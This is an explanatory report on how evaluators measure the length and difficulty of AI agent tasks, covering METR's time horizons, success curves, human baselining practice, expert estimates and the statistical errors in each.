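# Choosing units for the length and difficulty of AI tasks

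## What a unit of task difficulty has to do

Companies, governments and independent testers find out what an AI system can do by giving it tasks and counting how many it completes. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark, and the result is usually a percentage. If one system scores 60% on a programming benchmark and another scores 60% on a cybersecurity benchmark, nobody can tell from the scores which system is more capable, because nobody has established which set of tasks is harder, or by how much.

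The percentages also don't show how close either system is to a dangerous ability. Developers and governments set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they say stronger safeguards are due. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has one for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating that research. It isn't clear how close a system that scores 60% on a benchmark is to that threshold. Knowing how a system ranks against others is not much more help. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research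 group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of capabilities.

A common unit of difficulty would fill part of this gap. It would let an evaluator put a ten-minute bug fix and a week of security research on one scale, state each system's ability as a point on that scale, and then ask how far that point is from a threshold.

### Tasks, agents and anchors

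Most of the tasks at issue are agentic, meaning that an AI model carries them out over many actions with tools and the evaluator scores them at the end. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. One task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes a person 9 minutes. Another is to make a program for testing trades run 30 times faster by writing code for graphics chips, which takes a person 8 hours. The same collection includes a multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script, which takes 3 seconds. That question is hardly agentic, but without such short tasks the scale would not go low enough to measure early models.

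A model cannot attempt the longer tasks without a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and runs it step by step. The model and scaffold together make up the agent, and a score reflects both. Evaluators also limit the time an agent may take and the number of tokens (fragments of text) it may read and write, so an agent can fail because it ran out of time or tokens.

A task suite is the set of tasks on which an evaluator compares models, and a task family is a group of similar tasks within it. The suite that METR used in early 2026 had 228 tasks in 79 families of one to 20 tasks each. An agent that solves one task in a family will probably solve the others, so METR gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

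Evaluators do not directly observe the ability an agent brings to every task or the difficulty a task poses for every agent. They infer both from successes and failures. The inferred numbers have no natural zero or unit. For example, adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. To fix the scale, evaluators express difficulty in terms of an anchor, a quantity that people already understand, such as human working time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this step capability anchoring and point to a precedent in reading tests, where the Lexile framework ties a unitless measure of ability to something interpretable.

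### Four kinds of unit

Human completion time is the time a person with relevant skills needs to finish a task successfully. METR pays such people, known as baseliners, to do the tasks while being timed and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. This unit is appealing because everybody has a sense of how long an hour of work is. There is also reason to expect tasks that take people longer to be harder for AI. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step.

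In an expert rating, someone who knows the field judges a task's difficulty without doing the task. The rating may be a number of points, an estimate of the hours required, or a skill tier, which is a level named after the kind of person who could do the task, such as apprentice or expert. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects, annotators estimated how many hours a fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Ratings also fill gaps in timed data. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid timed result for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

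Relative placement requires no data from people. If nearly every model solves one task and only the strongest solve another, the second task is harder for AI, however long either would take a person. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, quantifies this by estimating test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together from the record of who solved what. The difficulty it estimates is latent difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index, the ranking mentioned above, uses a method of this kind without an anchor. This lets Epoch combine many benchmarks into one measure, but a five-point gain on the index doesn't correspond to anything a reader could picture.

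Evaluators can also count the tokens, steps or money that a task takes. The money may be the bill for running the agent or the fee a person would earn. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of 1,400 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, uses fees, which total more than $1 million. Counting tokens and steps takes almost no extra work, but the counts depend on who does the task as well as on the task itself. An agent often writes a program in one go that a person would build up by trial and error, so the agent and the person take different numbers of steps to do the same job.

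### The success curve

Whatever the unit, an evaluator needs a rule that links a task's difficulty to an agent's chance of success. For human completion time Kwa and colleagues use a success curve with two numbers for each agent:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the agent's successes and failures.

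When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, the exponential equals 1 and p is one half. The 50% horizon is therefore the human completion time at which the curve gives the agent an even chance of success. At the 80% horizon, p is 0.8, so the exponential equals one quarter and log h − log t equals 1.386/β, where 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope β of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, this difference is 2.31. Since 2 raised to the power 2.31 is just under 5, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 2 hours. The whole curve for this agent is as follows.

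| Human completion time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% |
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

The agent's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. The agent still succeeds almost a quarter of the time on tasks four times as long as its horizon, and it reaches 99% only when tasks are as short as about 3 minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons, partly because they would depend heavily on a few faulty tasks and on the exact shape of the curve.

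Published slopes use different bases for the logarithm, and a reader who mixes them up will get the wrong horizon. Nguyen and Fithian use base 2. A METR research note of March 2026 gives the 80% horizon as h(1/4)^(1/β), which holds only for natural logarithms. Kwa and colleagues write only "log". The agent above has an h of 10 hours and a base-2 slope of 0.6, for which METR's formula gives an 80% horizon of one hour instead of the correct two. Dividing a base-2 slope by 0.693 converts it to a natural one, so 0.6 becomes 0.87.

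The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on the agent's slope, so it varies from agent to agent. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69 in base 2. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model of early 2026, the figures in METR's note give a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes, a tenfold gap. Because the gap varies this much, a quoted horizon should include its success rate.

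### What a horizon does not measure

A 12-hour horizon means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people about 12 hours. It does not mean that the model can work for 12 hours without supervision. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects this misreading in its list of frequent questions, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for skilled people who are new to the project, closer to a freelance contractor than to a colleague who knows the code. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a remark by MIT Technology Review that METR's chart was often misinterpreted because its measures are complex.

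The 50% success rate at an agent's horizon is an average over tasks that are easy for the agent and tasks that it cannot do. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that wants to hand over a particular two-hour job therefore learns little from the horizon about that job, and would do better to have the agent try it several times.

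### Five requirements

The four kinds of unit have different weaknesses, so an evaluator needs a standard for comparing them. Five requirements cover most of what can go wrong. They closely resemble a checklist that Nguyen and Fithian propose for any anchored scale.

First, someone has to be able to measure the unit on every task, at a reasonable cost and with a known error. Human time doesn't always meet this requirement, because there may be nobody who can complete the hardest tasks. The size of the error matters too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 10 hours could then be anything from a little over 4 hours to 23 hours.

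The unit must mean the same thing on every task. Hours of work do so only if the evaluator carefully defines what counts as one task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems add up to a thousand hours, but a thousand people could each solve one and finish in about an hour. METR treats them as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Money can also be inconsistent across tasks, because a fee can reflect how scarce a skill is as well as how much work the job involves.

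A unit of task difficulty can be precise and consistent but still useless if it does not predict AI success. For example, one agent could have a horizon of 3 minutes and another a horizon of 20 minutes, even though the weaker agent does nearly as well as the stronger on tasks of both lengths. The almost sevenfold difference in horizons would then exaggerate the difference in performance. METR's research note calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty to models, even on the software tasks for which METR developed the method. Only statistical tests on a given task suite can show whether the proxy is good enough for that suite.

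To support claims about the speed of progress, a unit also needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal gains in ability. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) illustrates this requirement with the Celsius scale, on which one more degree is always the same amount of extra heat, and argues that no existing measure of AI capability meets it. Time horizons are usually plotted on a logarithmic axis, where equal steps are equal multiples. But Nguyen and Fithian found that on METR's suite, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A unit with uneven steps can still rank agents, but evaluators have to correct for the unevenness before they can use it to tell whether progress is accelerating.

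Finally, the unit has to extend to harder tasks, because models improve quickly and a scale that stops too low can't distinguish the best ones. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its enlarged suite as nearly saturated. No task in it was longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, but the full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Part of the trouble is that extending the unit to harder tasks conflicts with the need to measure, because the longer a task in METR's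 suite is, the more often its human completion time is a guess (Cotra, 2026).

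## Timing people on the tasks

Collecting human completion times takes a lot of work. An evaluator has to find people who can do the tasks, give them the conditions an agent will have, pay them, decide when to stop them, and combine several times into one length. Some of these choices change a task's length by a quarter, others by a factor of ten or more. METR's practice is the easiest to follow because it has published both its procedure and its raw times.

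The first version of METR's suite had three parts, and Kwa and colleagues used a different timing method for each. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) contributed 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. RE-Bench contributed seven open-ended research problems in machine learning. SWAA (software atomic actions) contributed 66 single steps, such as deciding which file to open.

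| | HCAST | RE-Bench | SWAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People timed | Outside contractors | Outside contractors | METR employees |
| Goal | Reach a target score quickly | Get the best score in 8 hours | Answer one question |
| Task length | Geometric mean of successful times | Fixed at 8 hours | Geometric mean of successful times |

On RE-Bench everyone gets 8 hours, so the human data determine the pass mark rather than the task's length. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for 7 to 9 hours.

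People made 807 attempts and worked for 2,529 hours in total. On SWAA, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. On HCAST and RE-Bench together, 286 of 558 did, or 51%. Kwa and colleagues also divide the 286 successes by about 460 attempts on HCAST alone, which gives 62%. The difference is probably due to RE-Bench, where people had no target to reach. Because a SWAA task lasts seconds, nearly all the hours went into the 558 longer attempts, at about four and a half hours each. Getting one successful time on a longer task therefore took almost nine hours of work on average, so the sample for each task is small. According to Nguyen and Fithian, people typically made about four attempts per task on METR's enlarged suite, and not all succeeded.

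### How skilled the people are

METR describes its task lengths as the times human experts take. Its baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and most of them attended a university in the world's top 100. But METR did not insist on credentials. *Contractor Software Engineers*, its job advertisement for this work, offered applicants a paid sample task lasting 15 minutes to 8 hours, and METR judged them on how well they did. A sample task directly tests whether someone can do this kind of work, but it also selects people who are good at such tasks. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. People closer to the average would take longer, so every task length would be greater if METR had timed them instead.

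Timing more skilled people would shorten the measured length of every task. In a note of January 2026, METR gives employees of AI companies as an example of engineers who would be faster than its baseliners. The spread in METR's timings gives a rough idea of how much faster. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) treats each successful time as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, whose natural logarithm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.78. A person one standard deviation faster than typical would need exp(−0.78), or 46%, of the typical time. Part of the spread comes from luck or from having met a similar problem before, so a pool of consistently faster people would probably not quite halve the lengths.

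If all recorded task lengths were shorter by the same factor, all horizons would shrink by that factor too, and neither the ranking of models nor their rate of improvement would change. Timing stronger people on hard tasks than on easy ones is a bigger problem. Suppose a typical engineer needs 1 hour for one task and 16 hours for another, and a top engineer works twice as fast. If typical engineers do the first task and top engineers do the second, the recorded lengths are 1 hour and 8 hours. The recorded gap is then three doublings instead of four, which understates the progress of an AI system that advances from the first task to the second.

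An evaluator may assign people this way to avoid paying someone for a day's work on a task they can't finish. METR tries to give baseliners tasks that suit them, though Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the matching is imperfect. Even random assignment would not remove the problem if only successful times count, because the people who finish hard tasks are stronger on average than those who don't. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes this argument and, by extending a curve fitted to the results of METR's baseliners, estimates that they succeed on about 22% of attempts at 16-hour tasks. At that rate, nearly four in five attempts don't count toward the task's measured length. If some of the same people attempted both short and long tasks, the evaluator could estimate how fast each person is and correct for it.

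Readers can't judge these times unless the evaluator says who took part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires evaluators to report at least the number of human participants and their qualifications. It also asks how they were recruited. Evaluators who report task lengths should give the same information and say which people did which tasks.

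### New to the code or familiar with it

A skilled person can still be slow on an unfamiliar project. Employees know which bugs have occurred before, where things are in the code and which fixes their organization would accept. METR designs its tasks to need little of this knowledge, but most real work depends on it.

Kwa and colleagues compared how long maintainers and contractors took to fix five recent issues from one of METR's code repositories. They first timed the maintainers, the staff who look after the code. They then gave issues to contractors, and maintainers graded the results as if reviewing a colleague's work. The researchers split one issue because it turned out to be two unrelated pieces of work. Times are available for both groups in four cases.

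| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Grade of contractor's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-file error in a plotting step | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 (ready to use) |
| Wrong weights in a resampling step | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 (needs changes) |
| Half of the two-part issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1 (ready to use) |
| Comments to add in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 (small faults) |

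Kwa and colleagues summarize this as a slowdown of 5 to 18 times. The difference in minutes is more consistent than the ratio. On every issue, the contractor took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainer. That looks like a fixed amount of time spent learning the code, though four cases are too few to be sure. A fixed addition would distort the times of short tasks far more than those of long ones. Ninety extra minutes make a 5-minute fix take 19 times as long but add only 15% to a 10-hour job.

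A small check on SWE-bench Verified fits this explanation. The benchmark's time ratings assume some familiarity with the code. Four issues rated at under 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while two rated at 1 to 4 hours took between 2 and 3 hours.

The case for timing newcomers is that an agent is usually a newcomer too. When Kwa and colleagues ran three models from 2024 on the repository issues, the models did about as well as they would expect from the contractors' times, and worse than they would expect from the maintainers' times. In 30 attempts, none of the models properly completed the job of adding comments, which took a maintainer less than five minutes. But contractors often had trouble because they didn't know the tools and techniques that the code relied on, whereas the models knew them but lost track of the larger project. So the match between the models'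 performance and the contractors' times may not last as models improve.

A company deciding whether to give an issue to an agent or to its own staff needs to know how long the maintainer would take. METR's lengths are too long for this purpose, and METR says they probably overestimate how long experts take, because people in their everyday jobs have much more context. Unfamiliarity with the code makes METR's lengths longer and above-average skill makes them shorter, but on these four issues unfamiliarity has by far the larger effect.

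### Instructions, tools and the clock

METR generally gives baseliners the same instructions and tools as agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. On HCAST, the baseliners worked in Vivaria, the software platform METR also used to run its agents, and METR recorded the baseliners' screens and audio to prevent cheating.

AI assistance is the main exception to ordinary working conditions. METR's advertisement allowed contractors to use the internet but not language models, and Kwa and colleagues discarded HCAST attempts in which people had used forbidden AI tools. RE-Bench baseliners did have access to AI tools, which may have raised their scores and so made the pass mark harder for agents to reach. A more basic problem with allowing AI help is that task lengths would shrink each time a better model came out, so the unit would depend on the AI ability it is meant to measure. Banning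 AI could also distort task lengths, because engineers who use it every day may have become slower without it. A task timed now could then come out longer than the same task timed a few years ago. An evaluator who adds new tasks to an old suite can check for this by having new baseliners repeat some of the old tasks.

The evaluator also has to decide when the clock starts. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, so a task recorded as 10 minutes long may contain as little as two and a half minutes of actual work. People also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to set up port forwarding, a way of routing network traffic.

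Counting the reading time is defensible, since an agent also has to read the instructions, and the extra minutes hardly matter on an 8-hour task. But it would have ruined the measurement for SWAA, because METR's usual setup adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to each attempt, and some SWAA tasks take less than 2 seconds. Kwa and colleagues therefore built a separate web application that started the clock after the general instructions and stopped it when the person chose an answer. Three or four METR employees attempted each question. Kwa and colleagues dropped the five questions that more than one person got wrong.

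### Pay and the time limit

With hourly pay alone, a slow worker earns more than a fast one for the same task. METR's advertisement offered $100 an hour plus two bonuses. Anyone who succeeded would get $50 for each hour that people took on average, and the fastest successful person would get another $100 for each of those hours. On a task that takes people four hours on average, the bonuses would be $200 and $400. If the fastest person succeeded in two hours, they would earn $800 in all, or $400 an hour.

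These bonuses encourage people to work quickly, but also to quit. A contractor who expects to fail can expect only the base rate and could earn more on an easier task. Kwa and colleagues report that the payment scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early. Some gave up on tasks that seemed within their abilities. On tasks with graded scores, the advertisement offered the larger bonus for the best score rather than the fastest success, so people had less reason to hurry. A bonus for persistence would produce more completed attempts on hard tasks, but it would also mean paying for more hours spent on failed attempts.

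METR paid for up to 8 hours per task. A limit is hard to avoid because timing people is expensive. A METR author put the cost at more than $150,000 in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a critique by someone who had written one of the tasks. In an example from the critique, one task takes people from 1 to 10 hours and another takes from 1 to 100 hours, with all times in each range equally likely. The people who finish within 8 hours have the same range of times on both tasks, so both get a length of about 4 hours by geometric mean. Without the limit, the lengths would be 4.8 and 39 hours.

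The example is extreme, but readers could spot the problem from the success rates, since 78% of people would finish the first task in time and only 7% would finish the second. Publishing the success rate next to each length at least lets readers see which lengths to distrust.

### Averaging the successful times

Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts AI success better than the arithmetic mean, and because human times are roughly log-normal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. For such times, the geometric mean estimates the median, the time that half of the successful people would beat, and one very slow person has a limited effect on it. The arithmetic mean counts a slow person's time in full and estimates the average number of hours an employer would pay for, so evaluators should use it to compare an agent's cost with human wages.

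METR's January note puts the difference at about 25%, with the arithmetic mean higher. The spread in the timings predicts roughly this figure. If each time has a log-normal spread of σ and there are n times per task, the arithmetic mean exceeds the geometric mean on average by a factor of

exp((σ²/2) × (1 − 1/n))

With METR's σ of 0.78, the factor is 1.16 for two timings per task and 1.26 for four, and it approaches 1.36 as the number of timings grows.

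Real times don't fit the formula's assumptions well. Korenblit, a data science student who reanalyzed METR's raw timings, found that even their logarithms have heavy tails and are skewed towards slow attempts, and that a heavy-tailed curve fits them better than a bell curve. A few very slow people can therefore noticeably raise a geometric mean. The median would be less affected, but with only two or three successes per task, it is hardly more informative than picking one person's time.

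For any single task, having few successful times causes more error than the choice of mean. By METR's estimate, 80% of individual successful times are within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length. The error falls with the square root of the number of times, so the factor is 2.0 for two successes and 1.6 for four. To get within 25% of the true length four times out of five, an evaluator would need about 20 successes per task, which few could afford. Random errors partly cancel across a suite, though, whereas using the arithmetic mean raises the estimated length of nearly every task. The two errors also affect horizons and doubling times differently.

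### Failed attempts

A task length based only on successful attempts leaves out much of the evidence, since at least 38% of attempts on METR's longer tasks failed. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures partly because estimating how the chance of success grows with time would have required far more attempts on each task. They also judged that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom, interruptions or lack of expertise in the task's field.

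Kwa and colleagues accept that the resulting task lengths are probably too short, particularly for the longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. If they include the failures and fit a success curve to the baseliners' results, as they would for an AI model, the baseliners' 50% horizon is only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to 8 hours. They think this figure is artificially low because the baseliners had an incentive to quit. Nobody knows how much of the gap is due to quitting and how much to tasks that were too hard.

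The simplest way to count failures is to divide the average successful time by the success rate. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR did this for several benchmarks that other groups had built. One was OSWorld, a test of using a computer through its screen, on which people succeeded 72.36% of the time. Dividing by 0.7236 makes every task 38% longer. The result has a concrete meaning: it is the total working time an employer should expect to pay for when hiring people one after another until one of them succeeds. If p is the success rate, this total is

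average successful time + ((1 − p)/p) × average failed time

The formula reduces to the average successful time divided by the success rate p only if failures last as long as successes, and they may not. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports on a benchmark of interactive puzzles that members of the public attempted 2,893 times, with a median of 8.1 minutes for successful attempts and 5.9 minutes for unsuccessful ones. In such a case, dividing by p would somewhat overstate the total. METR does not divide by the success rate on its own suite because it regards some of the failures as irrelevant, and it notes that this may make its horizons on that suite look low compared with those in other domains.

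Survival analysis is a more careful method. Medical researchers developed it for studies that end while some patients are still alive, when they know only that those patients survived at least that long. Similarly, if someone gives up after three hours, the evaluator learns that the task would have taken that person more than three hours. The method finds the task length that best fits both the completed times and these lower limits. METR wrote in its January note that survival analysis would increase its task lengths, but it has not adopted the method.

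The method assumes that people who quit are otherwise like those who carry on. But people often quit because they can see they are far from finished, and then the estimate is still too short. Wrong answers are a different problem, because someone who submits one after an hour thought they had finished, and more time might not have helped.

### One task under four conventions

Suppose five contractors attempt a task with an 8-hour limit. Three succeed, after 1, 4.5 and 6 hours. The fourth gives up after 2 hours, and the fifth is still working at the limit.

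| Convention | Calculation | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of successes | Cube root of 1 × 4.5 × 6 | 3 hours |
| Arithmetic mean of successes | (1 + 4.5 + 6) / 3 | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Survival analysis | Log-normal times with METR's spread of 0.78; failures count as "more than 2 hours" and "more than 8 hours" | About 4 hours 30 minutes |
| Arithmetic mean divided by success rate | 3.83 / 0.6 | 6 hours 23 minutes |

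The longest of these lengths is more than twice the shortest, although they all come from the same five attempts. The five contractors worked 21.5 hours for three successes, so hiring people until one succeeds would take an average of 7 hours 10 minutes of work. This is longer than any of those lengths because the two failures lasted longer on average than the successes.

If the evaluator decides that the contractor who quit after 2 hours was just bored and removes the attempt, the survival estimate drops only from about 4 hours 30 minutes to 4 hours 15 minutes, while the length based on the success rate drops from 6 hours 23 minutes to 5 hours 7 minutes. Survival analysis gives little weight to people who leave early, because knowing that the task takes more than 2 hours rules out few plausible lengths. Dividing by the success rate gives a bored person as much weight as someone who struggled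 for the full 8 hours.

Survival analysis is the safer way to count failures in a pool like METR's, where some people quit because another task pays better. The evaluator has to record how long each attempt lasted and whether it ended with a correct answer, a wrong answer, a decision to quit or the time limit.

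## Estimated times and expert ratings

Some tasks never get a successful timed attempt. The evaluator may not have asked anyone to try, contractors may have preferred other tasks, or everyone who tried may have failed. METR had to estimate the lengths of around 24 of the 170 tasks (14%) in the first version of its suite and 29% of the tasks in the enlarged version.

### How accurate the estimates are

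If METR has no time from a successful attempt at a task, a researcher estimates the task's length, sometimes after consulting an expert. For some tasks, METR instead uses the time someone took to complete the task while checking it for faults. That person may already have known what the task involved, so these times could be too short.

To check the estimates, METR looked at tasks that had both an estimate and at least one successful timing. The researchers had made the estimates first, so the timings could not have influenced them. According to METR's note of March 2026, 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true length, compared with about a factor of 3 for a single successful timing. So a task estimated at 8 hours probably takes between 2 and 32 hours.

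An estimate is still worth more than that range suggests. On the logarithmic scale that METR uses for timing errors, estimates have a spread of 1.05 and single timings a spread of 0.78. Measurements should be weighted by the inverse square of their spread, so an estimate is worth (0.78/1.05)², or about 55%, of a successful timing. The geometric mean of two independent estimates would have a spread of 1.05/√2 = 0.74, slightly better than one timing. Since METR needed almost nine hours of paid work for each successful timing on its longer tasks, asking a second expert is cheap by comparison. The gain is smaller if both experts overlook the same difficulty, which can easily happen when they know the task only from its instructions.

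METR drops the estimate once it has a successful timing. An evaluator who has only one timing would do better to combine it with the estimate. With METR's spreads, the best combination weights the logarithm of the timing at 64% and the logarithm of the estimate at 36%. If the timing is 2 hours and the estimate is 8 hours, the combined length is 3.3 hours. Four out of five combined lengths would be within a factor of 2.2 of the true length.

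The factor of 4 may be too optimistic for the tasks where estimates are most needed. METR could check its estimates only on tasks that somebody had completed, but it uses them for tasks without a successful timing, including some that everyone who tried failed to complete. An expert has less information to base an estimate on when nobody has finished the task.

Random errors also do more harm at the top of the scale. Suppose a suite has 100 tasks that really take 4 hours and 10 that really take 16, and all their lengths are estimated. With METR's spread, about 9% of the 4-hour tasks and half of the 16-hour tasks will get estimates of 16 hours or more. About 14 tasks will then appear to take at least 16 hours, but nine of them really take 4. METR expects that the lengths of most of the longest tasks in its suite are overestimated for this reason. A model that solves these tasks gets credit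 for longer work than it has done, which raises the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

METR tested how much errors in task lengths affect its time horizons. When it capped all lengths at 8 hours, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%. It also multiplied the lengths by additional random errors, recalculated the horizons on 200 datasets for each level of error, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons without any error. For Claude Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. The 80% horizon rose by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes, because a hard task whose recorded length is too short makes an agent look less reliable on short tasks than it is.

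The extrapolation is fragile. When METR added about as much error as the data already contained, the 50% horizon rose by anywhere from 0 to 150%. METR therefore can't rule out any value from 0 to 60% for the correct reduction in the horizon.

Doubling times are less sensitive than horizons to errors in task lengths, because an error affects the horizons of successive models in similar ways. ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, both measured and estimated, in its final results. The confidence intervals of the horizons widened by 14%, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. However, METR found that errors in task lengths made little difference to 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5, when models were not yet close to the top of the suite, so a trend that relies on the newest models is more sensitive to these errors than one that goes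 back to 2019.

### Time brackets and exam times

Annotators can also choose a time range instead of a single number. OpenAI had software developers do this for SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 issues. They put 194 issues at under 15 minutes, 261 at 15 minutes to an hour, 42 at 1 to 4 hours, and 3 at over 4 hours.

To fit a success curve, an evaluator has to turn each bracket into a number. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the second bracket is 30 minutes. The lowest bracket has no obvious middle. The middle is about 4 minutes if the bracket starts at 1 minute and about 9 if it starts at 5. Choosing 5 minutes instead of 1 more than doubles the estimated length of 39% of the issues in the benchmark.

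Sorting estimates into brackets hides the annotators' errors but doesn't reduce them. If the annotators were as accurate as METR's researchers, an issue that really takes 30 minutes would end up in the right bracket only about half the time. The brackets are also meant for someone familiar with the code, so they aren't comparable with the times of METR's contractors. Only 45 issues are rated above an hour, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate a horizon of several hours with any precision.

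Exam time limits make it easier to estimate how long questions take, because the organizers have already decided how much time to allow for the whole set. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 questions and lasts 180 minutes. When METR compared time horizons across domains, a researcher who had taken this exam four times assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, with the others evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If the times add up to 180 minutes, they range from just under 5 to 24 minutes.

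METR then adjusted these times for how often a student would succeed. It assumed a strong student, who gets about 10 of the 15 questions right and ranks among the top 250 or so in the United States. It put this student's chance of success at 98% on the first question and 10% on the last. Dividing the working times by these rates leaves the first question at about 5 minutes but raises the last to 4 hours. The assumed success rates therefore widen the range of task lengths more than the assumed working times do. METR notes that the lengths would be shorter for the best students, and that it chose this level to roughly match the people its other human times are based on.

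For MATH, another collection of competition problems, the same researcher worked through a sample of questions and recorded the times. These are real timings, but they come from one person, so every length on the benchmark depends on that person's speed and favorite topics.

### Language models as judges of length

A language model can read a task, or the record of an agent doing it, and estimate how long a person would need. These estimates cost almost nothing, so researchers are trying to calibrate models to make them, hoping to replace human timings. Averaging a hundred answers from the same model would remove most of the randomness, but not any error that all the answers share.

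An evaluator should test the judge as METR tested its researchers, on tasks with timings the judge hasn't seen. These timings contain errors too. With METR's spread, even a perfect judge would disagree with one in five single timings by more than a factor of 2.7. For a judge as accurate as METR's researchers, the disagreement would have a spread of √(1.05² + 0.78²) = 1.31, so one estimate in five would differ from the timing by more than a factor of 5.3. An evaluator who attributed all of this disagreement to the judge would reject a judge as accurate as the people it would replace.

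A judge that avoids extreme answers would distort the trend even if its average error were small. Suppose it estimates 15-minute tasks at 30 minutes and 16-hour tasks at 8 hours. The true range is six doublings, but the judge's estimates span only four. If a series of models took two years to cover this range, their doubling time would appear to be six months instead of four.

A language model's estimates of task length can also be circular. The model may rate a task as long because AI models tend to fail at such tasks, perhaps having been trained on reports of those failures. Its ratings would then predict AI success very well but no longer measure human time. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the model's estimates with human timings on just the tasks that are quick for people but hard for models, or the reverse. They should also keep using the same version of the model, since a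 new version could change the estimated length of every task in the suite.

### Levels, tiers and points

On a time scale, an hour of routine work counts the same as an hour of work that only a few specialists could do. Other kinds of ratings can distinguish the two.

Programming contests usually label their problems by level. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of such problems, sorts them into easy, medium and hard. METR found that models' success fell much more steeply with human time on LiveCodeBench than on METR's own suite. METR suspects that the hard problems are harder than the easy ones in ways other than length. Many contest problems depend on an idea, and a competitor who doesn't have it gains little from another hour. The person who sets a problem's level can take this into account.

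Three levels (easy, medium and hard) are too few for a precise scale, and the steps between them may not be equal. A "hard" problem in a contest for beginners may be easier than a "medium" problem in one for experts, so an evaluator who combines several contests needs someone to rate a sample of problems from all of them by the same standard.

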